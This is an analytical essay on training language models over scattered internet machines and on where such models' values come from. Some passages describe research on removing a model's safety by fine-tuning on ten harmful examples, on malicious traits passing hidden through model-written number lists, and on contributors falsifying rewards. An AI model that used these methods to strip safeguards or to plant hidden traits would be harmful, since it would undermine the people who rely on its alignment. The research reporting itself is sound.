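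If companies stopped releasing weights, these groups would be a more likely source of new base models than the internet collectives, at least at first. They have larger machines, and several have already completed training runs much larger than Covenant-72B's. A community could then do its own post-training on Apertus or Marin, though it would again be relying on another developer's choices, which it could at least inspect.

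### How fast internet runs are growing

Covenant-72B took eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 and came out 15 or 16 months later. To turn that into a yearly rate, raise 8 to the power of 12 ÷ 15.5:

8^(12 ÷ 15.5) ≈ 5.

So the largest training runs over the internet grew about fivefold a year between those two models. Epoch AI estimates that decentralized training has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. Both figures can be right because the growth rate depends heavily on the period measured.

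| Start | End | Months | Increase | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | 8.5 | 4.8× | 9× |
| Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | 7 | 1.7× | 2.4× |
| INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | 15.5 | 8× | 5× |
| INTELLECT-1 | December 2026, with no larger run | 24 | 8× | 2.8× |

Measuring growth from 2020 gives a high rate because the early experiments were tiny. At twentyfold growth a year, a run four years before INTELLECT-1 would have used about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a single processor sustaining 400 trillion operations a second could finish in about a quarter of an hour. A project of that size can grow a thousandfold by borrowing a few dozen good GPUs. INTELLECT-1 used 112 data-center GPUs at its peak, and another thousandfold increase would require one of the largest clusters in the world.

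The older trend has not held since then. If it had continued from INTELLECT-1, the largest training run over the internet would have used about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by March 2026, slightly more than Marin's run. By December it would have used 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 50 times the compute used for Covenant-72B.

The rates in the table are also uncertain because they rest on only three models, so one large run could change them considerably. If a collective finished a model five times the size of Covenant-72B in early 2027, the rate since INTELLECT-1 would rise back above fivefold a year. The last row may also slightly understate growth, because it counts nine months in which the next record model may have been in progress. For a forecast, threefold to fivefold a year seems a more reasonable starting point than twentyfold.

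The number of machines has grown even more slowly than the computation. By Clark's count, Covenant-72B had only about 40 percent more chips than INTELLECT-1 at its peak. The rest of the eightfold increase in computation must have come from faster chips, longer training and steadier use of the machines. Newer GPUs will keep helping, but large companies can buy them too, and a run can last only so many months before its model is out of date. To gain on those companies, collectives would have to recruit many more contributors than any internet run has had.

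## Reinforcement learning on scattered machines

Reinforcement learning (RL) can use many machines that are too small or too poorly connected for pretraining, because most of the work is generating answers. A machine doing this needs a copy of the model and some problems. It sends back little more than text, and it doesn't compute gradients or exchange anything with other contributors.

Writing answers also needs much less memory than training. A model's weights usually take 2 bytes per parameter, while training typically takes about 16, because the machine also has to store gradients and the optimizer's running totals. A model with 32 billion parameters therefore needs 64 gigabytes for writing answers and about 512 for training.

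RL tolerates delay, too. An answer from a slightly outdated copy of the model is still right or wrong, so it can still be used for training. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Rewards rose just as fast when the answers came from weights up to four steps old as when they came from the current weights. The trainer and the machines that write answers therefore don't have to wait for each other, an arrangement called asynchronous RL.

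### One cycle of INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect used this method in spring 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, starting from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Each cycle had five steps:

1. **Send.** A training cluster that Prime Intellect controlled sent the new weights to contributors through relay servers. The 62-gigabyte file took 14 minutes on average.
2. **Generate.** Contributors' machines wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems. A formula based on a machine's address and the step number chose its problems, so nobody could pick the easy ones.
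3. **Grade.** A program gave each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Code had to pass every test, because partial credit might have encouraged the model to memorize the public ones.
4. **Check.** Trusted machines used TOPLOC to confirm that the right model had written the text. They also looked for answers that a contributor had cut short to save computing time.
5. **Update.** The training cluster adjusted the weights to make the better answers more likely, and the cycle began again.

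In the main run, sending new weights to contributors took 14 minutes, and contributors then took about 29 minutes to produce enough checked answers for a batch. The total, 43 minutes, is about as long as two 21-minute training steps, so the trainer was learning from answers about two steps old and was almost never idle.

Contributors had little to upload. An answer of 10,000 tokens is roughly 40 kilobytes of text, and its TOPLOC proof adds about 80 kilobytes. Even if all 4,096 answers in a batch were that long, the uploads would total about half a gigabyte, split among all the contributors. By contrast, each Covenant-72B contributor had to upload about 2 gigabytes at every merge.

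Writing answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them, or 82 percent of the total. So outsiders could in principle do that share of the work without a machine that could train the model.

### Who could join

The run was permissionless. Software on a contributor's machine checked its GPU, memory, storage and connection, registered the machine on a blockchain ledger, and waited for an invitation from Prime Intellect's server. The system penalized and removed machines whose answers failed verification.

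Jaghouar and colleagues point out that gaming cards can generate answers, but a typical home user would still have struggled to take part. The weights alone would need three 24-gigabyte cards. Downloading them on a 100 Mbps connection would take 83 minutes, during which the trainer would complete about four more steps. The run had more than 800 machines, but the report's acknowledgments name only 18 contributors, at least one of whom seems to be an author. The list may be incomplete, but it suggests that a few operators supplied many machines each.

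A saboteur could do less damage here than in Covenant-72B, because contributors sent answers rather than changes to the weights. But contributors' machines also ran the model's code and reported the rewards, and the checks that Jaghouar and colleagues describe only require a reward to fall within allowed limits. A dishonest contributor might therefore have been able to mark a wrong answer as right. A collective could guard against this by regrading a random sample of answers on machines it trusts.

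The arrangement also left Prime Intellect in control of everything that shaped the model, including the problems and the graders. Both can carry values, as the next section explains. Contributors supplied most of the computation but had no say in what the training rewarded.

### Problems that teach the model nothing

The RL algorithm behind INTELLECT-2, GRPO, compares each answer with other answers to the same problem. In its simplest form:

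advantage = reward − average reward for that problem

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets −0.25 and becomes less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an unfiltered set of math problems, and its rewards barely improved. When they kept only the problems the model had solved one to four times in eight attempts, its rewards rose significantly.

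The INTELLECT-2 team collected 285,000 problems, about nine-tenths in mathematics and the rest in programming, and used the same small model to filter them by difficulty before training. During the run, they also discarded any problem whose answers all got the same reward, and kept collecting until they had a full batch of useful ones. The extra work falls on the machines that write answers, so it suits scattered contributors.

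Large models were still hard to keep stable. GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the trainer started on the current batch. It limits the effect of a rising ratio for right answers but not for wrong ones. If a token in a wrong answer has become 100 times more likely, an advantage of −0.25 becomes −25, and that token alone can ruin the update. Jaghouar and colleagues capped the ratio at 4, which limits the result in this example to −1. Training became much more stable, though it still eventually became unstable.

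QwQ-32B was less stable than a DeepSeek model built on the same pretrained weights. Jaghouar and colleagues suspect this is because Alibaba had already trained QwQ with RL.

### What INTELLECT-2 gained

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
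| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

These are small gains. AIME has 30 problems a year, so 2.2 points is less than one extra problem. The model got slightly worse at following instructions, probably because it was trained only on mathematics and programming. The training was also meant to teach it to think for a requested number of tokens, with a penalty of 0.3 for every 1,000 tokens it was off, but it still couldn't do this reliably by the end of the run.

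Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small improvement more to the starting model than to the method, since Alibaba had already trained QwQ extensively with RL and left less to gain. They expected larger improvements to require a better base model or better problems. INTELLECT-2 is therefore good evidence that scattered machines can do RL on a 32-billion-parameter model, but weak evidence that they can make one much better.

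### INTELLECT-3 and the return to one cluster

For its next model, released in November 2025, Prime Intellect went back to a single data-center cluster. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes two months of work on 512 NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The team started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, used six datasets totaling about 217 billion tokens, mostly step-by-step reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1-0528 model. By the usual formula, one pass through them takes about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a quarter of the compute used to pretrain INTELLECT-1. A shorter stage then taught the model to use tools.

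The last stage of training was RL on problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and on web research and repairing real software. About three-quarters of the GPUs generated answers, and the rest trained the model.

| Test | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.8 | 84.6 | 83.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 88.0 | 82.0 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 69.3 | 61.5 | 62.5 |
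| GPQA Diamond | 74.4 | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.6 | 13.3 | 15.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 81.9 | 73.9 | 75.3 |

INTELLECT-3 beat GLM-4.5-Air, Z.ai's own finished version of the same base model, on all six tests, so an outside company got better results from the same pretrained weights. On four of the tests, INTELLECT-3 also beat the DeepSeek model it had learned from, which suggests that RL added something beyond imitation. Senghaas and colleagues don't give scores for the base model, however, so it is impossible to say how much each stage contributed. Scores were still rising when training stopped.

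The improvement was probably narrower than these tests suggest. In mid-2026, the *INTELLECT-3* page on CloudPrice, a price-comparison site, ranked the model 37th in mathematics but 211th overall.

Slow connections alone don't explain the return to one cluster. At 16 bits per number, INTELLECT-3's weights fill about 212 gigabytes. Over links as fast as INTELLECT-2's, sending them would take about 48 minutes, or roughly two of INTELLECT-3's 25-minute training steps. The run accepted answers up to eight steps out of date.

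The kind of problem may matter more. A math answer is text, but a model repairing software has to run commands, read the results and try again, for up to 200 turns. Senghaas and colleagues ran more than 4,000 sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running untrusted code) at once for the programming problems alone. Jaghouar and colleagues had warned that the protection on INTELLECT-2's contributor machines was enough only for simple programs. A collective could keep the sandboxes on trusted machines and let strangers run only the model, but more of the work would then need a data center.

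A single cluster also made it easier to replace the weights while the model was still writing an answer. Without these mid-answer updates, each step took more than twice as long.

A company that had already made scattered RL work returned to one cluster when it wanted a strong model and could afford the cluster. This doesn't show that scattered RL failed, and a collective without that money might still choose scattered machines, but it shouldn't expect them to be the easier option.

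### What Prime Intellect does now

The newest model in the series appears to be Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3.1* (2025), which is INTELLECT-3 with more RL on mathematics, programming and tool use. The company also uses newer models from elsewhere for its own work. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how more than 2,000 AI agents rewrote the company's coding tool over two weeks, using 200 billion tokens from GLM-5.3, a later model in the family that INTELLECT-3 started from.

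Prime Intellect now mostly sells training, computing power and model hosting to businesses. It raised $130 million in July 2026, according to Axios' *Pro Rata Premium First Look* (2026). Prime Intellect's *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* reports more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue. Customers who use its hosted RL service don't need to recruit contributors, because Prime Intellect runs both the trainer and the machines that generate answers.

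Outsiders still contribute, but now they contribute environments, which are sets of problems together with the programs that grade the answers. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* advertises more than 2,500 community-made environments, up from just over 500 when INTELLECT-3 came out. For a group with its own values, writing environments could be a better way to influence a model than lending GPUs, because the person who writes the grader decides what counts as a good answer.

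### Hermes 4.3

Nous Research tested a different kind of distributed post-training. Its *Introducing Hermes 4.3* presents the planned assistant, based on ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B-Base. The company trained the assistant twice, once conventionally and once on Psyche, where 24 nodes in different data centers exchanged updates through DisTrO.

The announcement calls this "post-training" without specifying which kind, but it was almost certainly supervised fine-tuning. Nous Research describes a fixed training set and nodes that exchange gradients, and mentions no generated answers or graders. If that's right, Hermes 4.3 provides no evidence about RL on scattered machines. The training was closer to distributed pretraining, because every node had to train the model and share its updates.

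The Psyche run averaged 144,000 tokens per second, and Nous Research reports that the exchanges added no time because they happened while the nodes were computing. That speed works out to about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each node, roughly the output of three processors that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second. The nodes were powerful machines, so the result is not evidence about what home computers can do.

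Nous Research says the Psyche version also did better than the conventional one on a range of tests, but its announcement gives no scores for the comparison. The two runs used different optimizers, so the difference could come from DisTrO, better-suited settings or chance. It's hard to see why scattering the machines would improve a model by itself, so it's safer to conclude only that it did no obvious harm. Nous Research released both versions, so other people can compare them.

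The company calls the model "neutrally-aligned" and says it ranks first on a test of how rarely models refuse requests. A later section discusses whether a model can be neutral.

### Whose weights these models started from

| Model | Starting weights | Post-training | Done on scattered machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | QwQ-32B, from Alibaba | RL | Writing answers |
| INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air-Base, from Z.ai | Supervised fine-tuning, then RL | Nothing |
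| Hermes 4.3 | Seed-OSS-36B-Base, from ByteDance | Almost certainly supervised fine-tuning | All of it, in one of two versions |

All three reach only the first degree of independence, even though Prime Intellect and Nous Research had both pretrained models of their own.

Covenant-72B-Chat comes closer to an assistant made entirely by a collective, but its makers trained it only on examples. None of the three runs in the table shows whether RL would have turned it into a strong reasoning model.

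### How far RL can lift a weak base model

RL can only reward an answer that the model actually produces. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

| Chance of solving the problem per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 | Sets of 16 needed, on average, to get one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 1.03 |
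| 5% | 56% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 15% | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 63 |

A weaker model can therefore need dozens of times as many attempts to learn from the same problem. A collective with many scattered machines could run some of these extra attempts, because contributors don't need to communicate with each other during them. But if the model never solves a problem, adding machines won't help it learn from that problem.

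RL is also a slow way to teach facts. A grade of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, so the grades for the 4,096 answers in an INTELLECT-2 batch carry at most 4,096 bits, or 512 bytes, the size of a short paragraph of plain text. A model that has read almost no Welsh won't learn the language from such grades.

When a model already has the basic skills, though, RL can improve it quickly. Prime Intellect reports that a model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family went from 34.0 to 57.7 percent on a test of office automation after about 11 hours of RL on 128 GPUs. The companies had built 2,500 practice tasks for this kind of work, so the gain may not carry over to other skills. Senghaas and colleagues also used RL to improve a small, 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at web research, after first showing it 884 examples. Alibaba had already trained that model to follow instructions.

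All of this evidence comes from models that large companies had pretrained and often post-trained. It suggests that RL could make a collective's model much better at tasks it can already do occasionally, especially if a program can check the answers. It gives little reason to think that RL could broadly make up for poor pretraining.

A collective has two obvious ways to get a weak model to the point where RL works. It can start with easier problems and move on to harder ones as the model improves, which preserves its independence but takes time. Or it can first fine-tune the model on a stronger model's answers, as Prime Intellect did with DeepSeek's. This is probably faster, but it gives up the third degree of independence, and the model may pick up more than math skills from the stronger model.

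Marin's Snowball is a more hopeful precedent, although it wasn't trained over the internet. It suggests that a group can build a capable assistant on its own base model if the pretraining recipe is good enough.

A collective can test fairly cheaply whether its own base model is ready for RL by having it attempt a few hundred problems 16 times each and counting how many it solves at least once. If it solves almost none, the money for RL would be better spent on more pretraining.

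## Where a model's values come from when no large developer trains it

A model with random weights has no preferences. Whatever it later favors or refuses comes from text that people gave it or answers that they rewarded. A collective that trains its own model could in theory choose all of this training data itself, but in practice it downloads much of it, because a good public dataset saves months of work. Many of those datasets were made partly with companies' models.

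### Web text and its filters

Most of a model's training data comes from the web, which covers some people's lives much better than others'. Speakers at an AI Alliance event in New York in 2026 said that 40 to 50 percent of web text is in English, although only about 5 percent of people speak English as a first language. According to AI Alliance's account of the event, language models also lean toward American and European opinions by default, and changing the prompt or translating the question doesn't fully correct this.

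A collective can look for text that the usual corpora miss. Common Crawl, the nonprofit whose copies of the web supply most public corpora, asked Masakhane, an African research community, to suggest web addresses for its crawler to start from. The crawler found more than 28 million new pages this way. If each had 700 tokens, that would be about 20 billion tokens, or 2 percent of Covenant-72B's training data. This is a useful addition, but most of a large corpus would still come from the same sources that other developers use.

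Filters then change the mix again. Suppose employers and strikers wrote equal numbers of the raw web's pages about strikes. If a filter keeps 15 percent of the employers' pages, because they read like reference works, and 3 percent of the strikers' pages, because they read like chat, the training data will contain five pages by employers for every one by strikers. This can happen even if the developers only wanted cleaner prose.

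Developers also add synthetic text, written by a language model, often because it is tidier than web pages or covers a subject the web covers badly. If that language model describes every labor dispute in the same careful tone, a model trained on thousands of its pages will probably learn that tone.

### Example conversations and graders

Public post-training datasets contain little about how people live. The AI company Cohere (2026) found that a smaller percentage of text had cultural content in every post-training dataset it studied than in pretraining data, a pattern it calls the "culture funnel". Datasets meant to improve reasoning or alignment consist mostly of technical tasks such as calculations and code. A group that waits until post-training to teach a model its culture will therefore find little relevant material in a standard dataset, and would have to write many of the examples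 itself.

In RL the grader matters most. When people compare pairs of answers, developers usually fit the grader's scores, r, to this formula:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 60 percent of raters prefer A, the two scores end up about 0.41 apart. During RL, a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point. If training ran until the model had nothing left to gain, the result would be:

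new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B) ÷ β)

With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 58. A model that used to give A and B equally often would now give A 98 percent of the time, even though 40 percent of the raters preferred B.

The starting model's odds of giving A also matter. If it gave A only once in 1,000 times, the same grader would raise that to between 5 and 6 percent. Real training runs stop earlier and use different penalties, so these numbers are only illustrative. Still, two groups could use an identical grader and get models with different leanings because their base models differed.

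Some developers replace most of the raters with a model that judges answers against written principles, as Anthropic did in 2022 in a method it named constitutional AI. A collective can write its own principles with few resources, but unless it also trains the judging model, another developer's training will determine how that model interprets a word like "respectful".

Even a grader that only runs code can affect a model's values. Suppose a problem asks for a program that collects strangers' home addresses from a website. A model that writes working code scores 1, and a model that refuses, or asks what the addresses are for, scores 0. Training on many such problems would teach the model to comply without asking. A collective can prevent this only if someone notices the problems and either removes them or changes the grading to reward a sensible question.

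A low refusal rate, like the one Nous Research advertises for Hermes 4.3, doesn't make a model neutral. If a user asks whether a city should cap rents, a model that never refuses still has to put some arguments first and give some more space than others, and it learned how to do that from somebody's text.

### What Covenant-72B inherited

Almost all of Covenant-72B's pretraining text, about 1.09 trillion tokens, came from DCLM. To make this corpus, Li, Fang and colleagues (*DataComp-LM*, 2024) trained a small classifier to tell good pages from ordinary ones, using about 200,000 examples of each. The classifier looks only at words and short word sequences. They kept the 10 percent of pages that it scored highest.

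Some of the good examples were popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The others came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4. A page about tenants' rights therefore had a better chance of reaching Covenant-72B if it sounded like GPT-4's answers. Teknium, a co-founder of Nous Research, compiled OpenHermes, so even a group that objects to corporate alignment helped pass on OpenAI's style.

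Based on the percentages Lidin and colleagues report, the last phase of pretraining included about 3.8 billion tokens of instruction data and 2.8 billion of synthetic web text, which some language model must have written. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, came from Google's Gemma 3. That choice probably has little effect on values, although a tokenizer that splits Welsh words into many small pieces makes Welsh more expensive to train on and use.

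The chat model inherited much more, because it learned to imitate whole answers. The first stage of its fine-tuning ran for 36,500 steps with 256 conversations in each:

36,500 × 256 ≈ 9.3 million conversations.

One person working full-time would need about 37 years to read every example at 30 seconds each, so Covenant AI can't have checked them all by hand. It applied two simple rules, dropping examples with long step-by-step reasoning and conversations with fewer than two messages, but neither has much to do with values.

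Lidin and colleagues describe the sources as open collections of conversations and instructions, along with post-training data for subjects such as code, math and science. For the conversations, they cite the paper on SmolLM2, a family of small models from Hugging Face. The SmolLM2 team's own collection, SmolTalk, consists largely of conversations generated with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It also includes a sample of OpenHermes and text generated with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. If Covenant AI used SmolTalk, as the citation suggests, its assistant learned how to talk to people, and probably when to decline requests, from three large companies' models.

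With no RL stage, the model's manners come from these examples and from whatever it absorbed in pretraining.

### What Pluralis-8B inherited

Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B only on FineWeb-Edu, a filtered subset of the larger FineWeb corpus. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) explain in *The FineWeb Datasets* that Llama 3 70B graded roughly 450,000 pages to train the filter, which then removed more than 90 percent of FineWeb's text. The people who lent Pluralis their gaming cards were therefore training a model on text selected using a Llama model's ratings of educational value. Pluralis-8B is a base model that nobody has turned into an assistant, so it hasn't been trained to answer questions the way another model does.

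Consilience comes closest of the large internet runs to the third degree of independence. Its FineWeb text was filtered mostly by hand-written rules, such as rules about repeated lines, rather than by a language model's grades. FineWeb-2 added text in many other languages, whereas DCLM and FineWeb-Edu are essentially English.

| Model and stage | Text | What came from another developer's model |
|---|---|---|
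| Covenant-72B, main pretraining | 1.09T tokens of DCLM | Part of the filter's training examples (GPT-4) |
| Covenant-72B, last phase | 14.2B tokens, mixed | At least the synthetic web text |
| Covenant-72B-Chat | 14.8B tokens, mostly conversations | Probably many of the answers (Llama, Qwen, GPT-4) |
| Pluralis-8B | 500B tokens of FineWeb-Edu | The grades that trained the filter (Llama 3) |
| Consilience 40B | 1.2T tokens of FineWeb, FineWeb-2 and code | No known part of the filter, though chatbots wrote some web pages |

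Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B therefore both miss the third degree, but the problem is much milder in their pretraining than in Covenant's chat data. People wrote most of the pages in DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, and the borrowed judgment only affected which pages were kept.

Replacing a borrowed filter would also take fairly little work. Grading 450,000 pages at a minute each would take 7,500 hours, or 75 hours each for 100 volunteers. A classifier like DCLM's needs no grades, only a large collection of text that the group considers good, such as its members' own libraries. Accepting the results would be harder. Li and colleagues chose their filter because models trained on its output scored well on standard tests, and a group that picks text for other reasons may get a model that scores worse, as Nous Research perhaps did with Consilience.

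### Leanings from pretraining

Replacing a filter would hardly be worthwhile if post-training erased everything a model had learned earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does for one kind of leaning. The web is full of stories and essays about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model might learn from them that AIs behave this way.

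Researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding synthetic documents about badly behaved AI made the models misbehave notably more in tests. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45 percent to 9 percent. Post-training weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

A collective could write documents about how it wants an AI to act and mix them into an ordinary corpus, without rebuilding the corpus around its values. If it trains on the usual web text and writes no such documents, its model will learn the web's stories about AI.

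The experiment tested how a model acts as an AI, though, so it provides little evidence about whether a model will favor landlords or tenants. Training data also contains far more about rent than about AI ethics, so adding a modest number of documents might have less effect on a model's views about rent.

It is also unclear whether the documents have to be part of pretraining. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment Pretraining* asked whether the effect comes from the documents' content or from the order in which the model reads them. The commenter proposed fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model on the same number and kind of documents, then post-training it as usual. If that worked equally well, a group could get the benefit by fine-tuning downloaded weights.

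The reading list *Pretraining on Aligned AI Data Dramatically Reduces Misalignment* traces the idea to *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, which Korbak, Shi and colleagues published in February 2023. They used a program to score the training text for faults such as toxic language. In their most successful method, they put a "good" or "bad" marker before each passage during pretraining, then asked the finished model for "good" text.

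This cut the rate of unwanted output by up to a factor of ten. It also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with the same feedback, which suggests that it is easier to prevent a behavior during pretraining than to remove it afterward. But the models were tiny, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and a program can detect toxic language much more easily than a political leaning.

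### Leanings from post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances on disputed subjects such as immigration throughout post-training. They started from the base versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 in several sizes. Supervised fine-tuning generally set the models' stances, and later training on people's preferences between answers rarely changed them much.

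Bhatia and colleagues argue that training on popular preference datasets does little to change a model's values because the better and worse answers often express similar values. When they trained models on a synthetic dataset whose paired answers expressed different values, the models' values shifted by amounts that depended on the training algorithm. A group that wants to use preferences to change a model's values therefore needs pairs of answers that express different values.

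This experiment is the best evidence that a group can set many of a model's values without pretraining it. Because it started with finished base models, it can't show how the same fine-tuning would have worked on a base model that was pretrained differently. The stances a model takes when asked directly are also only part of how it behaves.

If fine-tuning examples set most of a model's stances, Covenant-72B-Chat's borrowed conversations look like a more serious problem, because Covenant AI took the most outside judgments during fine-tuning.

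Fine-tuning can also undo what earlier fine-tuning did. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, got OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests by training it on 10 harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They found that fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened its safety, though to a lesser extent. So a member who fine-tunes a group's model for bookkeeping might accidentally remove some of the values the group spent months teaching it.

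### Traits that pass through model-written data

Reading model-written examples before training on them doesn't always protect a model from picking up traits of the model that wrote them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it write thousands of lists of up to ten numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on the lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the second copy named the owl more than 60 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent before fine-tuning.

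The same thing happened with a model that earlier training had made malicious. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the lists it generated, then trained another copy of the original model on what remained. That copy still gave some harmful answers to unrelated questions.

The number lists generally lost this effect when the two models came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved a limited version of the effect mathematically. If two models start from the same weights, one small step of training the second on any text to imitate the first can't make it less like the first in the trained trait.

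Covenant-72B started from its own random weights, so it probably didn't pick up hidden traits from answers written by Llama or GPT-4. It could still learn anything visible in those answers, such as a cautious tone or a habit of listing both sides. A group that fine-tunes a Qwen model on text from another Qwen model has more reason to worry about hidden traits.

A collective whose members all adapt copies of one base model also risks spreading values through synthetic data. Suppose a member gives its copy a strong political slant, uses that copy to write math problems, and donates them to the common pool. The problems could show no sign of the slant and still move everyone else's copies slightly toward it. Nobody has shown this happening in a real project, and the experiments on this effect used simple traits and a lot of data from a single source. A collective could reduce the risk by recording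 which model wrote each piece of synthetic text and by generating that text with an unrelated model where it can.

### Project Tapestry's first milestone

Project Tapestry is trying to find out how much of a culture it can put into a model by training. Its first test, Milestone Zero, ended on 1 September 2026, and AI Alliance published a report about it on 10 September. The test used four sites: one run by BharatGen in India, one run by Monash University in Australia, and two others in Sydney and Virginia. The sites trained and tuned shared models by exchanging weights, without moving their training data.

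AI Alliance reports that halving the number of merges in Tapestry, with total training held constant, made the result about a third worse. In the original DiLoCo experiments, merging a twentieth as often did little harm. Merging less often probably did more harm in Tapestry because its sites merged only a few times, so losing half of those merges left them with very little exchange. The data probably also differed more between sites than it did in DiLoCo.

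The site in India had more GPUs and a better network than the one in Australia. It finished training on its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its partner. This technical problem could also affect a model's values. If the member with the most hardware finishes before the others' updates arrive, its copy will reflect mostly its own text, even if everyone agreed to contribute as equals. When one site dropped out, however, the others kept training on the latest update they had.

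AI Alliance reports that further pretraining on culturally grounded text changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change its behavior in open-ended use.

#### The Egyptian experiment

This finding appears to come from test software that a contributor posted on GitHub in June 2026. *Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot* (jneums, 2026) describes 11 runs, most of them with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. One copy of the model trained on Arabic Wikipedia articles about law, religion, family, ethics and civic life. Another trained on about as much Arabic text on subjects like weather, sports and mathematics. Comparing the two separates the effect of the content from the effect of training on more Arabic.

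Each copy then answered ten questions based on the World Values Survey. The answers place a country or a model on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. Each axis runs from about −1 to 1. The main measure was how far the model moved toward Egypt's position on the map.

| Run | Version of the model | Extra movement toward Egypt from the cultural text | What varied between repeats |
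|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Assistant | +0.080 ± 0.011 | Random seed |
| 6 | Assistant, with freshly collected articles | −0.008 | Random seed |
| 7 | Assistant | +0.040 ± 0.044 | Choice of articles |
| 9 | Assistant, with steadier training | +0.088 ± 0.030 | Random seed |
| 11 | Base model | +0.051 ± 0.017 | Choice of articles |

Run 6 repeated Run 5 with new articles and showed no effect, although Run 5 had looked like a clear success. Run 5's small margin of error had covered only the randomness within one collection of text. Jneums then began to vary the articles as well, which is a much better test that other studies of cultural training would benefit from copying.

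In Run 11, the base model moved toward Egypt by three times the spread between repeats. When jneums repeated the run with the assistant version, the effect disappeared. The pull may therefore be real in a base model, and Alibaba's post-training may make a model harder to move. But the pull is small, about one-fortieth of the length of an axis. The four text samples in Run 11 also weren't fully independent, because each took about 70 percent of the same pool and any two shared most of their articles. A new pool might give a different result, as it did in Run 6.

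The run also failed jneums's test, which required the cultural text to move the model at least 0.05 toward Egypt in absolute terms. The text moved it 0.039. Here too, the result is more believable because jneums wrote down the threshold in advance.

Jneums tested behavior by describing a situation, letting the model write what it would do, and having a program match the answer to the most similar action on a list. In run 5, jneums found no change in behavior. In run 10, jneums found that the base model moved 0.067 toward Egypt, but had estimated Egypt's position by eye from a published map, and later replaced the estimate with exact figures that put Egypt in quite a different place. AI Alliance's conclusion that behavior didn't change significantly seems fair on this evidence, but a single program that matches answers by similarity could easily miss a subtle change.

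The experiment is also a weak test of what cultural text could do in pretraining. None of the text collections had much more than 800,000 tokens, while Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion, roughly 45 million times as many. An encyclopedia article about marriage can teach a model what customs exist, but it is less useful for learning how a family in Cairo would settle an argument. Novels, advice columns and recorded conversations would probably teach more about behavior.

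AI Alliance made the gap between survey answers and behavior one of three subjects for Milestone One, which it scheduled for September to November 2026. It also planned to train a small base model from scratch by the end of that year.

### Whether values need a new base model

Post-training is probably enough to set the values that show up in ordinary requests, such as what a model refuses or how it presents a familiar dispute. *Value Drifts* found that fine-tuning examples set most stances, and groups like Nous Research already post-train other companies' base models to change what they refuse. A group with a few thousand well-written conversations should try post-training before it spends millions of dollars on pretraining.

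The case for a new base model depends on how a model behaves in situations that the examples don't cover. Nobody can write an example for every request, and in an unfamiliar case a model may fall back on patterns from pretraining. Tice and colleagues could still detect leanings from pretraining after post-training, which fits this view. In Run 9 of the Egyptian experiment, the assistant version favored refusing every harmful request before training on the Arabic articles, and about 88 percent of them afterward. In Run 10, the base model stayed at 88 percent throughout, so the extra training may have returned the assistant to the level of its base. That would also fit, but the 12 percent difference looks like a single question out of eight, so it may well be a coincidence.

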